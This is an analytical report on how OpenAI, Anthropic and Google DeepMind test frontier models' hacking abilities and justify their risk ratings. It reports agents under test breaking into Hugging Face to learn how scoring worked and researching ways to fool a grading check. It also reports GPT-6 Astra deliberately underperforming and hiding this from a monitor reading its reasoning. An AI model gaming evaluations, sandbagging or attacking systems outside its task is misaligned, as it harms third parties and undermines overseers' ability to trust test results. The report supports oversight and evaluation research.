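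Anthropic and OpenAI have also supported public exploit benchmarks. Xiao and colleagues released SCONE-bench, a set of 405 smart contracts that attackers had already exploited. They acknowledged the dual-use concern but argued that attackers "already have strong financial incentives to build these tools independently" and that defenders could use the benchmark to find flaws first. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) announced the release of tasks and tools based on 117 smart-contract vulnerabilities. OpenAI stressed that the vulnerabilities were historical and publicly documented, and said the release would support research on measuring and managing AI's cyber abilities.

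Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes in the tasks. OpenZeppelin (2026), a blockchain security company, reviewed EVMbench and found that it treated as severe at least four flaws that nobody could exploit in practice. In May 2026, Inspect Evals corrected one of the Google DeepMind challenges after a user reported a problem. The instructions had asked for a password hash, a scrambled form of the password, when the correct answer was the password itself.

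### Whether the releases have done harm

ExploitGym, AgentCyberRange, SCONE-bench and EVMbench do not describe any attack that used their published tasks. This is only weak reassurance, because the accounts were written around the time of release. Such harm would also be hard to trace. An attacker who exploits an old flaw leaves much the same evidence whether the method came from a benchmark, a write-up or a model, and a model trained on a public range may show no visible sign of it.

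In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on ExploitGym, a public benchmark, attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they attacked it mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The harm came from the models under test, and keeping the tasks private would not necessarily have prevented it. But publication affected the agents' plans. After reading the ExploitGym paper, they expected a check on how they obtained each flag and researched ways to fool it. According to METR, OpenAI does not appear to have used that check.

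The risk from publication therefore has to be judged mostly by what each kind of material would add to an attacker's existing options.

| Material | What an attacker would gain | Misuse case for secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Logs, solutions and task-level results for unfixed flaws | A new attack, or a strong clue to one | Strong until a fix is in place |
| Working exploits for fixed flaws | Attacks on computers without the update | Moderate |
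| Large, realistic ranges with automatic grading | A place to train and test hacking models | Moderate, but weaker now that AgentCyberRange is public |
| Ordinary CTFs built on known techniques | Little beyond existing write-ups | Weak |

A tester may still have good reason to keep ordinary CTFs private to avoid contamination, but only while it is using them. OpenAI, for example, could probably publish its retired CTF set with little risk of contaminating its tests or helping attackers.

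### Developers who know the tasks

AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, gave a different reason for keeping details of its methods confidential, which was "to prevent the risk of manipulation if revealed" (AI Safety Institute, 2024). It was referring to all its tests, not only the cyber ones, and did not explain what it meant by manipulation. It may have meant that a developer who knew the tasks could train a model to do well on them, or to do badly on purpose.

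There is some evidence that developers train models on test material, at least by accident. Tech and Finance Blog's *AI Agent Benchmarks in 2026* reports that OpenAI found recent frontier models had been trained on solutions to SWE-bench Verified, a public coding benchmark. This does not show that the training was intentional or that any private cyber suite leaked. An inflated cyber score would make a model look more dangerous than it is, which would probably lead to unnecessary safeguards.

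Tuning a model to stay below a capability threshold would be worse, because a dangerous model could then go without the safeguards it needs. AISI's statement is evidence that testers worry about this, but not that any developer has done it. It seems technically feasible, since ordinary safety measures already lower scores without removing the underlying ability. When Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's usual filters on, the filters blocked 88.2% of attempts before the model used any tools, and none of the other attempts made progress towards an exploit. With the filters off, the model solved 120 tasks. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks even without the filters.

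A developer could lower a model's score without knowing the test tasks, by training it to refuse hacking requests or to give up early. Testers can guard against that by insisting on a version without safeguards and checking the logs for refusals and low-effort attempts. Keeping the tasks secret helps against a narrower trick, in which the developer makes the model fail on the test but leaves it fully capable elsewhere.

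Secrecy can only do this if the developer doesn't know the tasks. OpenAI's staff know what is in Sandbox Bench, however well the company hides it from outsiders. Suites held by AISI or a contractor could offer more protection if the developer has not seen the tasks or recovered them from logs of earlier tests.

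## OpenAI's internal hacking tests and its Critical rating

OpenAI has reported scores on an internal CTF set since 2024. The GPT-4o system card describes a set of 172 tasks of four kinds: attacking web applications, reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), exploiting programs on remote machines, and breaking encryption. The tasks range in difficulty from high-school to university to professional competitions. GPT-4o worked on a machine with Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with hacking tools, and could revise its approach after an error. OpenAI judged that the model didn't advance real-world exploitation enough to reach medium risk on the scale it then used, and rated it Low.

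The card for o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, gives more of the rules. OpenAI allowed 12 attempts at each task, with up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt. Within those 12 attempts, o1 completed 46% of the high-school tasks, 13% of the university tasks and 13% of the professional ones. This rule is generous to the model. If a model solves a task in only 6% of single attempts, its chance of at least one success in 12 independent attempts is

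1 − (1 − 0.06)^12 ≈ 52%

so a task can easily count as solved even though the model nearly always fails it.

An earlier version, o1-preview, had scored 50%, 25% and 16%. The newer model did worse at every level, and its university score was about half the old one. CTF scores evidently change for reasons other than hacking skill, so a later increase may not mean that a model is better at hacking.

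### Where the tasks came from

OpenAI says the 172 tasks in the GPT-4o card came from hacking competitions. If so, OpenAI wrote none of them and kept only its selection private, which gives little protection against contamination.

The name of the set changed over time. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2-Codex uses the heading "Capture-the-Flag (Professional)", which suggests that the school and university tasks no longer mattered much. The GPT-6 Astra card calls the retired set "Capture the Flag (Internal)". The set appears to have begun as a selection of public tasks, but neither name shows whether OpenAI later added its own, or how many.

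OpenAI also used CTFs to train a model, to find out how dangerous it could become. In August 2025 the company was releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain. Testing gpt-oss only as released would have missed the main risk, which was that an attacker could train it further. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), all at OpenAI, therefore trained gpt-oss to solve CTF challenges in an environment where it could write and run code, and then compared it with other models on OpenAI's risk tests. The retrained model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had already rated below High.

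OpenAI used that comparison in place of a pass mark, because it had no CTF score that defined High. It considered o3 safe in this respect, and gpt-oss was weaker. The argument depends on the earlier verdict on o3 and on the team's skill at training. A group with more computing power or better methods might have made gpt-oss more capable.

### The rise from 27% to 76%

GPT-5 scored 27% on OpenAI's CTF challenges in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a version built for long programming jobs, scored 76% in November. OpenAI published both scores in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* and wrote that it expected later models to continue the trend.

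OpenAI announced that it would plan and evaluate as though each new model could be High, though it did not conclude that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was. In the announcement, it described High partly as the ability to develop working remote exploits for zero-days. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI also pointed to how much longer its recent models could work on their own, which makes brute-force attacks more practical.

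This restraint about the rating seems right. A CTF task has a planted flaw and a known solution, and the player knows that both exist. A model could solve every such task and still fail to find a new flaw in software that professionals have spent years hardening. The score could also rise only 24 more points, so the set was about to stop being useful as a measure of progress just when OpenAI most needed one.

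It is harder to say how much of the 49-point rise reflects greater hacking skill. If both models' training data included many published solutions, contamination would have raised both scores, so it would explain high scores better than a sudden jump. But the later model could have trained on more competition material or more tasks of a similar kind. The longer working time that OpenAI mentioned probably contributed too, and being able to work for longer is a real gain in ability even if the later model has no more security knowledge than its predecessor.

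### The cyber range

OpenAI ran GPT-5.2-Codex on its CTF set, on CVE-Bench, a public benchmark of known flaws in web applications, and on an internal cyber range. Unlike a single CTF task, the range can test whether a model combines separate skills in the right order. A separate part of the system card covers testing by the contractor Irregular. The card gives each of these four about a page.

In the Astra card, OpenAI names the CTF set and CVE-Bench as the tests it had used to assess High, and retires both as saturated. It also retires VulnLMP, another test from earlier cards, in favour of newer benchmarks and work by experts. The cyber section gives no score for the range and does not list it among the retired tests. This omission is strange because OpenAI's definition of Critical includes carrying out whole attacks, which a range measures more directly than other kinds of test.

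### From High to Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently minimise the risks of a model that reaches High before deploying it. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also do this during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends which safeguards a model needs, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

OpenAI first treated a launch as High for hacking on 5 February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a specialised programming model (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026). A month later, GPT-5.4 Thinking became the first general-purpose model to receive the High safeguards (*GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, 2026). By July, OpenAI was treating the whole GPT-5.6 family as High, including the flagship, Sol, and two cheaper models, Terra and Luna (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026).

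The phrase "treating as" commits OpenAI to the safeguards without claiming that the model has the ability. The company took the same approach on 7 August 2026 in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*. The night before, it had concluded from experts' assessments and tests over the previous few days that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, which was then unreleased. The post contained no scores. OpenAI announced that it was pausing internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and that it would monitor the model's reasoning and actions wherever it used tools, including during training.

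OpenAI had already paused some frontier training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. On 28 August, it restarted the large training run it had held back, under the new rules. Four days later, it announced that it believed Astra met the Critical threshold, having moved from "cannot rule out" to "meets" in 25 days. It released the model two days after the announcement.

How much evidence OpenAI needed depends on how it worded the rating. A developer needs only results that raise doubt to say that it can't rule out Critical, but it should be able to match what the model did to the definition of Critical before saying that the model meets the threshold.

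### Two ways to be Critical

OpenAI rates a model Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. The second is that it can devise a new attack strategy and carry it out from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

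The zero-day condition requires exploits in many hardened, critical systems, so one exploit would not meet it, however impressive. The whole-attack condition does not require this breadth, but the model must both devise a new strategy and carry it out.

OpenAI does not specify which condition Astra met. It summarizes the rating by saying that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can discover unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out new attacks on them, with nobody directing it step by step. This is close to the zero-day condition but a little looser. "Well-protected" replaces "hardened" and "critical", the phrase about all severity levels is missing, and a model that nobody directs step by step could still need some human help. The summary may be a plainer version for a general audience, but it is the closest OpenAI comes to explaining how the results fit the definition.

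### The public benchmarks

None of the four public benchmarks could have shown by itself that Astra met either condition. ExploitBench and ExploitGym both give the model a known flaw to exploit, so they don't test whether it can find flaws. Contamination may also have contributed to Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench.

ExploitGym is the broader of the two benchmarks. Of its 869 challenges, 502 concern ordinary programs written in C or C++, 181 concern Chrome's V8 engine and 186 concern the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. OpenAI gave credit only if the model recovered a flag that the system generated during the run and a second AI model confirmed that the exploit used the intended flaw. Astra scored 42.4%, so ExploitGym, unlike ExploitBench, still leaves plenty of room for higher scores.

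SEC-Bench Pro does test discovery, though only of flaws already on record. It has 183 confirmed flaws in V8 and SpiderMonkey, the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox, and the model must produce an input that triggers the flaw. OpenAI found that the public grader could not reliably tell whether a model had triggered the right flaw, so it added an AI agent that reads the model's log and checks whether repairing the relevant files makes the input harmless. OpenAI reported the improvement to the benchmark's maintainer, but anyone who reruns the tasks with the original grader may get a different score.

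SRE-Bench tests reverse engineering on 262 compiled programs. Each has six objectives, and a model must meet all six to solve the challenge. Given four attempts, Astra solved 260 challenges (99.2%), against 180 (68.7%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark was new to OpenAI's system cards, and Astra nearly saturated it. Reverse engineering is useful for finding flaws in software whose source code is secret, but a high score on SRE-Bench doesn't show that a model can find them.

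The public results show that Astra was much stronger than Sol and had most of the component skills. They give little evidence of whether Astra could use those skills on a hardened system in which nobody had already found a flaw.

### The private benchmarks

Astra scored 39.0% on OpenAI's rebuilt version of ExploitBench, which also starts from known flaws. However, Astra used two zero-days during the test, and these are direct evidence for the zero-day condition.

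Sandbox Bench tests that ability more deliberately, since nearly all the flaws in it are zero-days. It gives the model the software's source code and an isolated copy to attack. The 22 challenges cover runtimes, which execute code; parsers, which read files in a particular format; and egress proxies, which control what a machine can send to the outside world.

| Target | Challenges | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
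|---|---|---|---|
| Runtimes | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| File parsers | 14 | 5 | 0 |
| Egress proxies | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| All | 22 | 10 | 1 |

The 45.5% success rate is a rough figure because there were only 22 challenges, each worth 4.5 percentage points. If these were a random sample of similar software, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 65%. But the difference between ten successes and one is too large to be due to luck.

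The targets match the definition less well. OpenAI writes that its security does not depend on this software, which is only the first layer of defence and runs inside containers, the operating system and hardened virtual machines. The test shows where strengthening the software would help. A model that breaks it has found and exploited unknown flaws, but has not broken through the layers that make the whole system hard to attack. Sandbox Bench therefore provides evidence for the part of the definition about zero-days, but little for the part about hardened critical systems.

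### The browser and the operating system

The expert-led tests are the strongest evidence for the Critical rating and the hardest to check. In a laboratory, OpenAI's security staff gave Astra widely used, hardened software, including a web browser and an operating system kernel, and asked it to find unknown flaws and use them to take over the target.

OpenAI prohibited human experts from sharing knowledge with Astra or influencing the direction of its work. They could monitor the tests for safety and confirm results. In ordinary AI-assisted research, an expert points the model at a promising part of the software, suggests ideas and stops it from following dead ends. OpenAI gave Astra a goal, the target's source code, working copies of the software and common research tools. Astra ran in Codex, OpenAI's standard scaffold for programming, at the Ultra reasoning setting. It had web access and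 could use up to 64 subagents, which are additional copies of a model that work on parts of the job.

Astra found several previously unknown flaws in the browser and produced a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the real product. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official stable release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. OpenAI describes the result as a full compromise, in which opening a web page file in the browser allowed the attack to escape the sandbox (the barrier between the browser and the rest of the computer) and run commands on the machine.

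Astra took less than 12 hours to get from an ordinary user account to full control of the operating system. This is called a local attack because the attacker must already be able to run programs on the computer. It would usually be one stage of a larger break-in.

OpenAI's two accounts of the operating-system result differ. On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that Astra had found several flaws and combined them into a chain. In the system card two days later, it wrote that Astra had found several flaws and used one of them to finish the exploit. The attack worked either way, but combining flaws is usually harder than using one, and a reader can't tell which account is right.

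These results closely match the kind of result the zero-day condition describes. The targets were real and hardened, the flaws were new, and the experts contributed no ideas. People played a small part. Astra spent 29 hours on a weakened copy of the browser, and people noticed this and set the new goal. Whether that counts as human intervention depends on how strictly one reads the definition. An attacker trying to break into real browsers would notice the same problem as soon as the attack failed.

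The case is weaker on breadth. The definition specifies "many" systems, but OpenAI describes success against two. It refers to several such tests without giving the number of targets or saying whether Astra failed against any. Two successes in two attempts would be much stronger evidence than two in ten. Some of the wider evidence comes from Irregular, which used Astra to find zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

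The evidence in September was even weaker for the whole-attack condition. Taking over a browser and taking over a kernel are important steps in an attack, but neither is an operation with its own strategy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) provides the best later evidence. It reported in December that both Astra models had solved a simulated company network with no planted way in. OpenAI did not have that report when it made the rating.

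The Critical rating is well supported but goes somewhat beyond the evidence. On a strict reading, OpenAI showed the required ability on a few systems and inferred it for many. The inference is reasonable, since a browser and a kernel are among the hardest targets, and a model that can break both in two days can probably break a lot of weaker software. It is also cautious, because if OpenAI was wrong, the result was a delayed release and unnecessary safeguards.

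### What an outsider could repeat

To repeat OpenAI's results on the public benchmarks, an outsider needs the tasks, the same scaffold and token budget, and a version of Astra that does not refuse them. OpenAI notes that its published Astra scores reflect the access given through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defensive security work, and not the model's normal settings. Under those settings, Astra's safeguards would block much of the work.

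| Evidence | Zero-day condition | Whole-attack condition | Could an outsider repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench and ExploitGym | Exploitation only, known flaws | No | Yes, with Daybreak Blue access |
| SEC-Bench Pro | Rediscovery of known flaws | No | Mostly, but OpenAI changed the grader |
| SRE-Bench | A supporting skill | No | In principle, since OpenAI lists it as public |
| Rebuilt ExploitBench | Recent known flaws, plus two zero-days | No | Roughly, by building a set from the same months |
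| Sandbox Bench | Zero-days in less protected software | No | No, while the software is unnamed |
| Browser test | Direct evidence | One stage of an attack | Not this test, but a similar one |
| Operating-system test | Direct evidence | One stage of an attack | Not this test, but a similar one |
| Irregular's suites | Zero-days in real products | Some multi-stage tasks | No, only Irregular or its clients |

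The results in the table that outsiders can repeat most easily are the least relevant to the definition of Critical. The results that fit the definition best depend on flaws that OpenAI can't responsibly describe until somebody has fixed them. OpenAI withholds the product names, the detailed configurations and how the attacks worked.

This could change, because OpenAI asked Astra to write reports and patches for the flaws it had found, and sent the findings to the software's maintainers. The maintainers can check whether the flaws are real and how serious they are, and could confirm this publicly once they have released fixes. They would need the logs to confirm that Astra worked without help or how long it took.

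An independent team could also run a similar test on another browser or version. It would be expensive. If all 64 subagents ran for the full 41 hours of the browser test, they would use more than 2,600 agent-hours. A success would be good evidence for OpenAI's claim, but a failure might only mean that the team had chosen a harder target or given up too early.

Failures are becoming harder to interpret. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on purpose on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch such behaviour reliably. The experiment shows that Astra can underperform when told to, but not whether it would do so unprompted. The result doesn't weaken the Critical rating, since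 a model can't fake a working exploit by holding back, but it does weaken any later finding that a model is below a threshold because it failed the tests.

### GPT-6.2 and the top of the scale

OpenAI gave its second Critical rating eleven weeks after the first. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's determination that both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol meet the threshold. OpenAI also called them the most capable models it had released for cybersecurity. Taken literally, that puts them ahead of GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model for finding and fixing flaws that OpenAI had announced twelve days earlier in *GPT‑6 Cyber*.

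OpenAI also changed how it presents the evidence. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, lists the evaluations that informed the Critical assessment under one heading and "additional informational assessments" under another. This is clearer than the Astra card, which lists its tests without marking which ones influenced the rating. The headings also differ slightly by risk. For biology and AI self-improvement, they refer to evaluations "used to assess" the threshold, and for cybersecurity to evaluations "used to inform the assessment". The cybersecurity wording fairly describes the Astra assessment, in which no score or combination of scores produced the rating.

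Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's framework, so another round of tests is unlikely to change the rating for a new model at least as capable as Astra, regardless of the tests' quality. OpenAI can still use the tests to measure how quickly hacking ability is growing, identify which systems are newly at risk, and help decide whether its safeguards are strong enough. In the Astra card, OpenAI bases its decision about safeguards on three kinds of catastrophe: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, the disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and a break-in to the international financial system that costs billions. None of OpenAI's own tests of Astra's hacking ability simulates any of the three.

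## Private cyber tests at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both relied on sets of short, unpublished hacking challenges in 2025, but within about a year these were too easy for their models. Anthropic then focused mostly on flaws in real software, while Google DeepMind worked with its contractor on a harder set.

### Anthropic's 58 challenges

In mid-2025, Anthropic was testing Claude on 58 CTF tasks in five categories, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of AI companies' safety tests.

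| Category | What the model has to do | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | Break weak or misused encryption | 22 |
| Web exploitation | Attack a web application | 15 |
| Exploitation | Take control of a flawed program | 9 |
| Reverse engineering | Work out what a program does without its source code | 8 |
| Network | Attack across connected machines | 4 |

Cryptography makes up more than a third of the 58 tasks, although real intruders are more likely to steal a password than to break a cipher. In the network category, one lucky run raises the score by 25 percentage points. A single total score would therefore be a poor guide to how well Claude could break into a company.

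Anthropic also used three cyber ranges and 39 of Cybench's 40 tasks. It uses Irregular's suite, so a contractor may have written some of the private tasks.

### Claude in live competitions

Live competitions, which Lee and colleagues used for CTFusion, give testers new tasks without requiring them to keep a test set secret. Between February and June 2025, Anthropic entered Claude in seven security competitions designed mainly for people, and later published the results in *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025). Five were CTFs, and two were rounds of the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC), in which student teams protect a network from human attackers.

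| Competition | Placing | Challenges solved |
|---|---|---|
| CCDC Western qualifier (February) | 10th of 28 | Defence only |
| PicoCTF, for high-school students (March) | 297th of 10,460 | 32 of 41 |
| HackTheBox AI vs Human (March) | 30th of 161 | 19 of 20 |
| CCDC Western regional (March) | 6th of 9 | Defence only |
| PlaidCTF, expert level (April) | Not given | 0 |
| DEF CON qualifier, expert level (April) | Not given | 0 |
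| Airbnb, for technology companies (June) | 39th of about 180 | 15 of 30 |

Human teams attempted the same tasks at the same time, so Anthropic could compare Claude's results with theirs, which most private suites don't allow. The comparison needs some care because many teams solved nothing. Claude placed in the top 3% of all PicoCTF teams, but in the top 5% when the 3,927 teams that solved nothing are excluded. In PlaidCTF, about 70% of teams scored zero, as Claude did.

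At the Airbnb event, Claude solved 13 challenges in the first hour, which put it in fourth place, but only two more in the next two days. A private suite with a short time limit would not have shown how little the extra time helped.

Placings also depend on factors unrelated to hacking ability. In the HackTheBox competition, the researcher responsible for the entry started Claude 32 minutes late. Anthropic estimates that starting on time would have moved Claude from 30th to 22nd overall, and from fourth to first among the eight AI teams. In the CCDC qualifier, staff mistakenly gave Claude an outdated tool, but the human attackers also went easier on it than on the other teams. In the CCDC regional, one server displayed an aquarium animation made of text characters at every login. The text filled Claude's context window, and Claude lost track of the login.

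Anthropic's post gives no version number for Claude, so readers can't match a placing to the scores in a particular system card.

### The end of Cybench and the internal CTFs

By April 2026, Claude models had reached the maximum score on Cybench. *Section 3*, part of a set of public notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists pass@1 scores of 89% for Claude Opus 4.5, 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 100% for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

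Anthropic judged in the card that Cybench was no longer informative enough about frontier models. It had run 35 of the 40 tasks, omitting the rest because of infrastructure limits, and Mythos Preview solved all 35 in each of ten attempts.

Anthropic warns that these scores may differ from the ones it published earlier, because it found that its grading had marked some correct submissions as wrong, which made Claude look weaker than it was. Outsiders could have caught the mistake on Cybench, which is public, but not in a private suite.

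Mythos Preview had also saturated nearly all of Anthropic's internal tests. Anthropic published no scores for the private CTFs in this card and wrote that it was considering whether to keep reporting CTF results. "Nearly all" implies that a few tests were still hard for the model, and readers would most want to know about those, since scores near 100% are not very informative.

### Real software instead of puzzles

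Anthropic gave two tests more weight than CTFs. One was CyberGym, a public benchmark of 1,507 tasks in which a model gets a broad description of an old flaw in open-source software and must reproduce it. With one attempt per task, Mythos Preview succeeded on 83%, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6 and 65% for Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic built the other test from its work with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in Firefox 147, which Mozilla fixed in the next version. Anthropic sorted the crashes that Opus 4.6 had produced into 50 categories and gave them to each model it tested. The model had to work out which crashes were useful and turn one into an exploit that could copy a secret file. It attacked only the browser's JavaScript engine, with no sandbox around it. Anthropic ran five attempts for each category, 250 in all, and gave full credit if the exploit ran code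 and half credit if it gained partial control.

*Overview*, another page of the public notes, reports a success rate of 84% for Mythos Preview and 15.2% for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview succeeded in 210 of 250 attempts and achieved full code execution in 181 of them, or 72.4% of all attempts. Half credit for the other 29 successes would give a score of 78.2%, so the 84% seems to include partial control as a complete success. Most of Opus 4.6's successes were probably partial, since Anthropic had earlier reported that the model had built a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts.

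The test is narrower than its number of attempts suggests, because nearly all the successful runs used the same two flaws, even when Anthropic had started the model from a different category of crash. The score therefore mostly measures how reliably a model can recognise and exploit two very useful flaws.

Anthropic noticed this and ran the test again without crashes from those two flaws. Mythos Preview still did best. Across the tests, it used four different flaws to run code, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably. Sonnet 4.6 scored higher after Anthropic removed the two best flaws. Based on a few transcripts, Anthropic suspects that Sonnet had been using its attempts on flaws it could recognise as promising but couldn't exploit, and did better when it had to look for others.

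*Overview* describes the Firefox test as a zero-day benchmark, but Mozilla had already fixed the flaws, and the model starts from crashes that somebody else found. The test measures exploitation and the ability to choose between flaws. Anthropic doesn't discuss contamination in its account of the test. The flaws were recent, which reduces the risk, but an Anthropic model had discovered them and Anthropic had already run hundreds of attempts to exploit them. Logs of that work would have given Mythos Preview an advantage if they had entered its training data.

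Anthropic tested vulnerability discovery by having Mythos Preview search real software. The model found zero-days in both open-source and closed-source programs with little human steering, and in many cases built working exploits for them. Outside partners tested an early version on private cyber ranges and other tasks. In one of their harder tests, it failed to find any new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's own results, since an early version with a limited token budget might do worse than the final model, but it does show that the model didn't always succeed against real software.

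The later cards continue the move away from CTFs. In its summary of the cyber results for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic names ExploitBench, ExploitGym, Firefox 147 and OSS-Fuzz. The last test shares its name with a Google service that automatically finds bugs in open-source software. Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, on almost every cyber test in the card, including these four. Anthropic still refers to an internal evaluation suite, on which the two 5.1 models matched or beat Mythos 5.

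OpenAI also ran ExploitBench and ExploitGym on GPT-6 Astra, so readers can compare the two companies' models if the scoring rules and token budgets match. They could never make this comparison with the private CTFs.

### Scores without a formal threshold

In mid-2025, the Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic tracked hacking ability under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, but had set no formal threshold for it. The wording that the Frontier Model Forum collected in January 2026, about enhancing or automating sophisticated destructive attacks, describes an ability that worries Anthropic, but it does not seem to have forced any particular decision about Mythos Preview. According to *Overview*, Anthropic restricted access to the model because of its hacking ability, not because the policy required it.

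The results still led Anthropic to limit Mythos Preview to vetted partners who would use it to secure software. Anthropic also set up monitoring for three kinds of use: those that are almost never legitimate, such as writing computer worms; risky uses with some legitimate purpose, such as developing exploits; and common uses that could also do harm, such as looking for flaws. It did not block any of these for the partners, but planned to block the first kind, and often the second, in strong models for general release.

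In June 2026, Anthropic released its next large model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 is the same model without those safeguards, for a small number of trusted partners.

Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold, but it treated Mythos Preview more strictly than many such thresholds would have required. Without one, outsiders can't tell what test result would oblige Anthropic to act in future. OpenAI's definition of Critical is loosely worded, but readers can compare it with the evidence and argue that a rating is wrong. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone, critics could have called the decision reckless but would have found it hard to show that it broke a rule.

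### Google DeepMind's first sets

Google DeepMind wrote the 13 in-house challenges in its 2024 paper on dangerous capabilities, and later used them alongside two outside collections. In its November 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute describes the difficulty of each set in tests of Gemini 2.5. The InterCode-CTF tasks were easy (undergraduate level), the in-house challenges were medium (graduate level), and the tasks from the training site Hack The Box were hard (professional level). Google DeepMind used all three sets mainly to judge what a model could do by itself.

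Google DeepMind judged uplift, meaning how much a model could help human attackers, using a set of 50 challenges described in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025). They identified seven typical kinds of attack, such as phishing and malware, from more than 12,000 real instances of people trying to use AI in cyberattacks and from Google's records of past incidents. They then asked which stages of each attack take the most time, money and skill, and looked for tasks that test those stages.

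Google DeepMind reasons that a model changes the threat most if it makes an expensive stage of an attack cheap. A model that writes slightly better phishing emails saves attackers little, because those emails are already cheap. But a model that finds a zero-day that would have taken an expert months could put an attack within reach of people who could never have afforded it. This reasoning justifies Google DeepMind's choice of tasks better than a list of standard CTF categories would.

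The tasks came from Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, which kept a library of unpublished CTFs. The AI Agent Index, a database of AI products, describes the test set for Gemini 2.5 Pro as an internal dataset. That is misleading for these 50 tasks, because the contractor also had the answers.

Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a relatively small model. It could run up to 30 commands per challenge and passed if the flag appeared anywhere in its commands or their output.

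| Difficulty | What it takes | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Strawman | Following basic instructions | 2 of 2 |
| Easy | A common flaw in a new setting | 4 of 8 |
| Medium | Several steps, such as combining flaws | 4 of 28 |
| Hard | Several insights and difficult programming | 1 of 12 |

The model succeeded in 40% of attempts at staying hidden but only 6.25% of attempts at exploiting flaws. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that hiding needs fewer long sequences of exactly correct commands. Many failures were simple typing errors, such as a wrong option or an invented setting. In others, the model kept trying small variations on an approach that wasn't working.

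Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.0 Flash could not give attackers breakthrough abilities. That is probably right, but the model's low score may be partly due to the limit of 30 commands. This limit is low for a task with several steps, and a model that makes typing errors needs spare commands to correct them.

### The alert threshold and the harder set

Google calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels, a name unrelated to OpenAI's Critical rating. Google sets an alert threshold below each one to warn that a model might reach the critical level before the next round of testing. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to pass the alert threshold for cyber uplift, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think passed it too. Google investigated and concluded that neither had reached the critical level.

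By November 2025, when Google published its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, the 50 challenges were nearly exhausted as a test. Google had stopped using its other cyber tests because they added little, and was concentrating on the 12 hard tasks.

| Model | Hard tasks in the 50-challenge set | New end-to-end set | Google's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1 of 12 | Not used | No breakthrough abilities |
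| Gemini 2.5 models | 6 of 12 | Not used | Alert reached, critical level not reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11 of 12 | 0 of 13 | Alert reached, critical level not reached |

Gemini 3 Pro found unintended shortcuts in two of the 11 tasks it solved. Google's experts read the transcripts and counted both as successes, because they judged that the shortcuts made the tasks only slightly easier and that the model could probably have solved them properly. Counting both is the cautious choice in a safety test, and readers who disagree can use nine instead because Google reported the shortcuts.

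The comparison between models is harder to judge. Google ran between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, depending on the model and the difficulty, and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. For a model that succeeds in 1% of attempts, the chance of solving the challenge is

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 10% with 10 attempts

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87% with 200 attempts

so the number of attempts could matter as much as a large difference in skill. If Gemini 3 Pro had more attempts than the 2.5 models, some of the rise from six to 11 comes from that. The jump from Gemini 2.0 Flash is even less exact, because later models could also search the web and may have had more than 30 commands.

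Google had expected the 50 challenges to become too easy and had developed 13 harder ones with the same contractor. Each old task tests one resource-intensive step, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw. The new ones simulate a whole attack, in which the model might have to gather information, break into a machine, map the network behind it and break into another. They also cover all seven kinds of attack in the 2025 framework.

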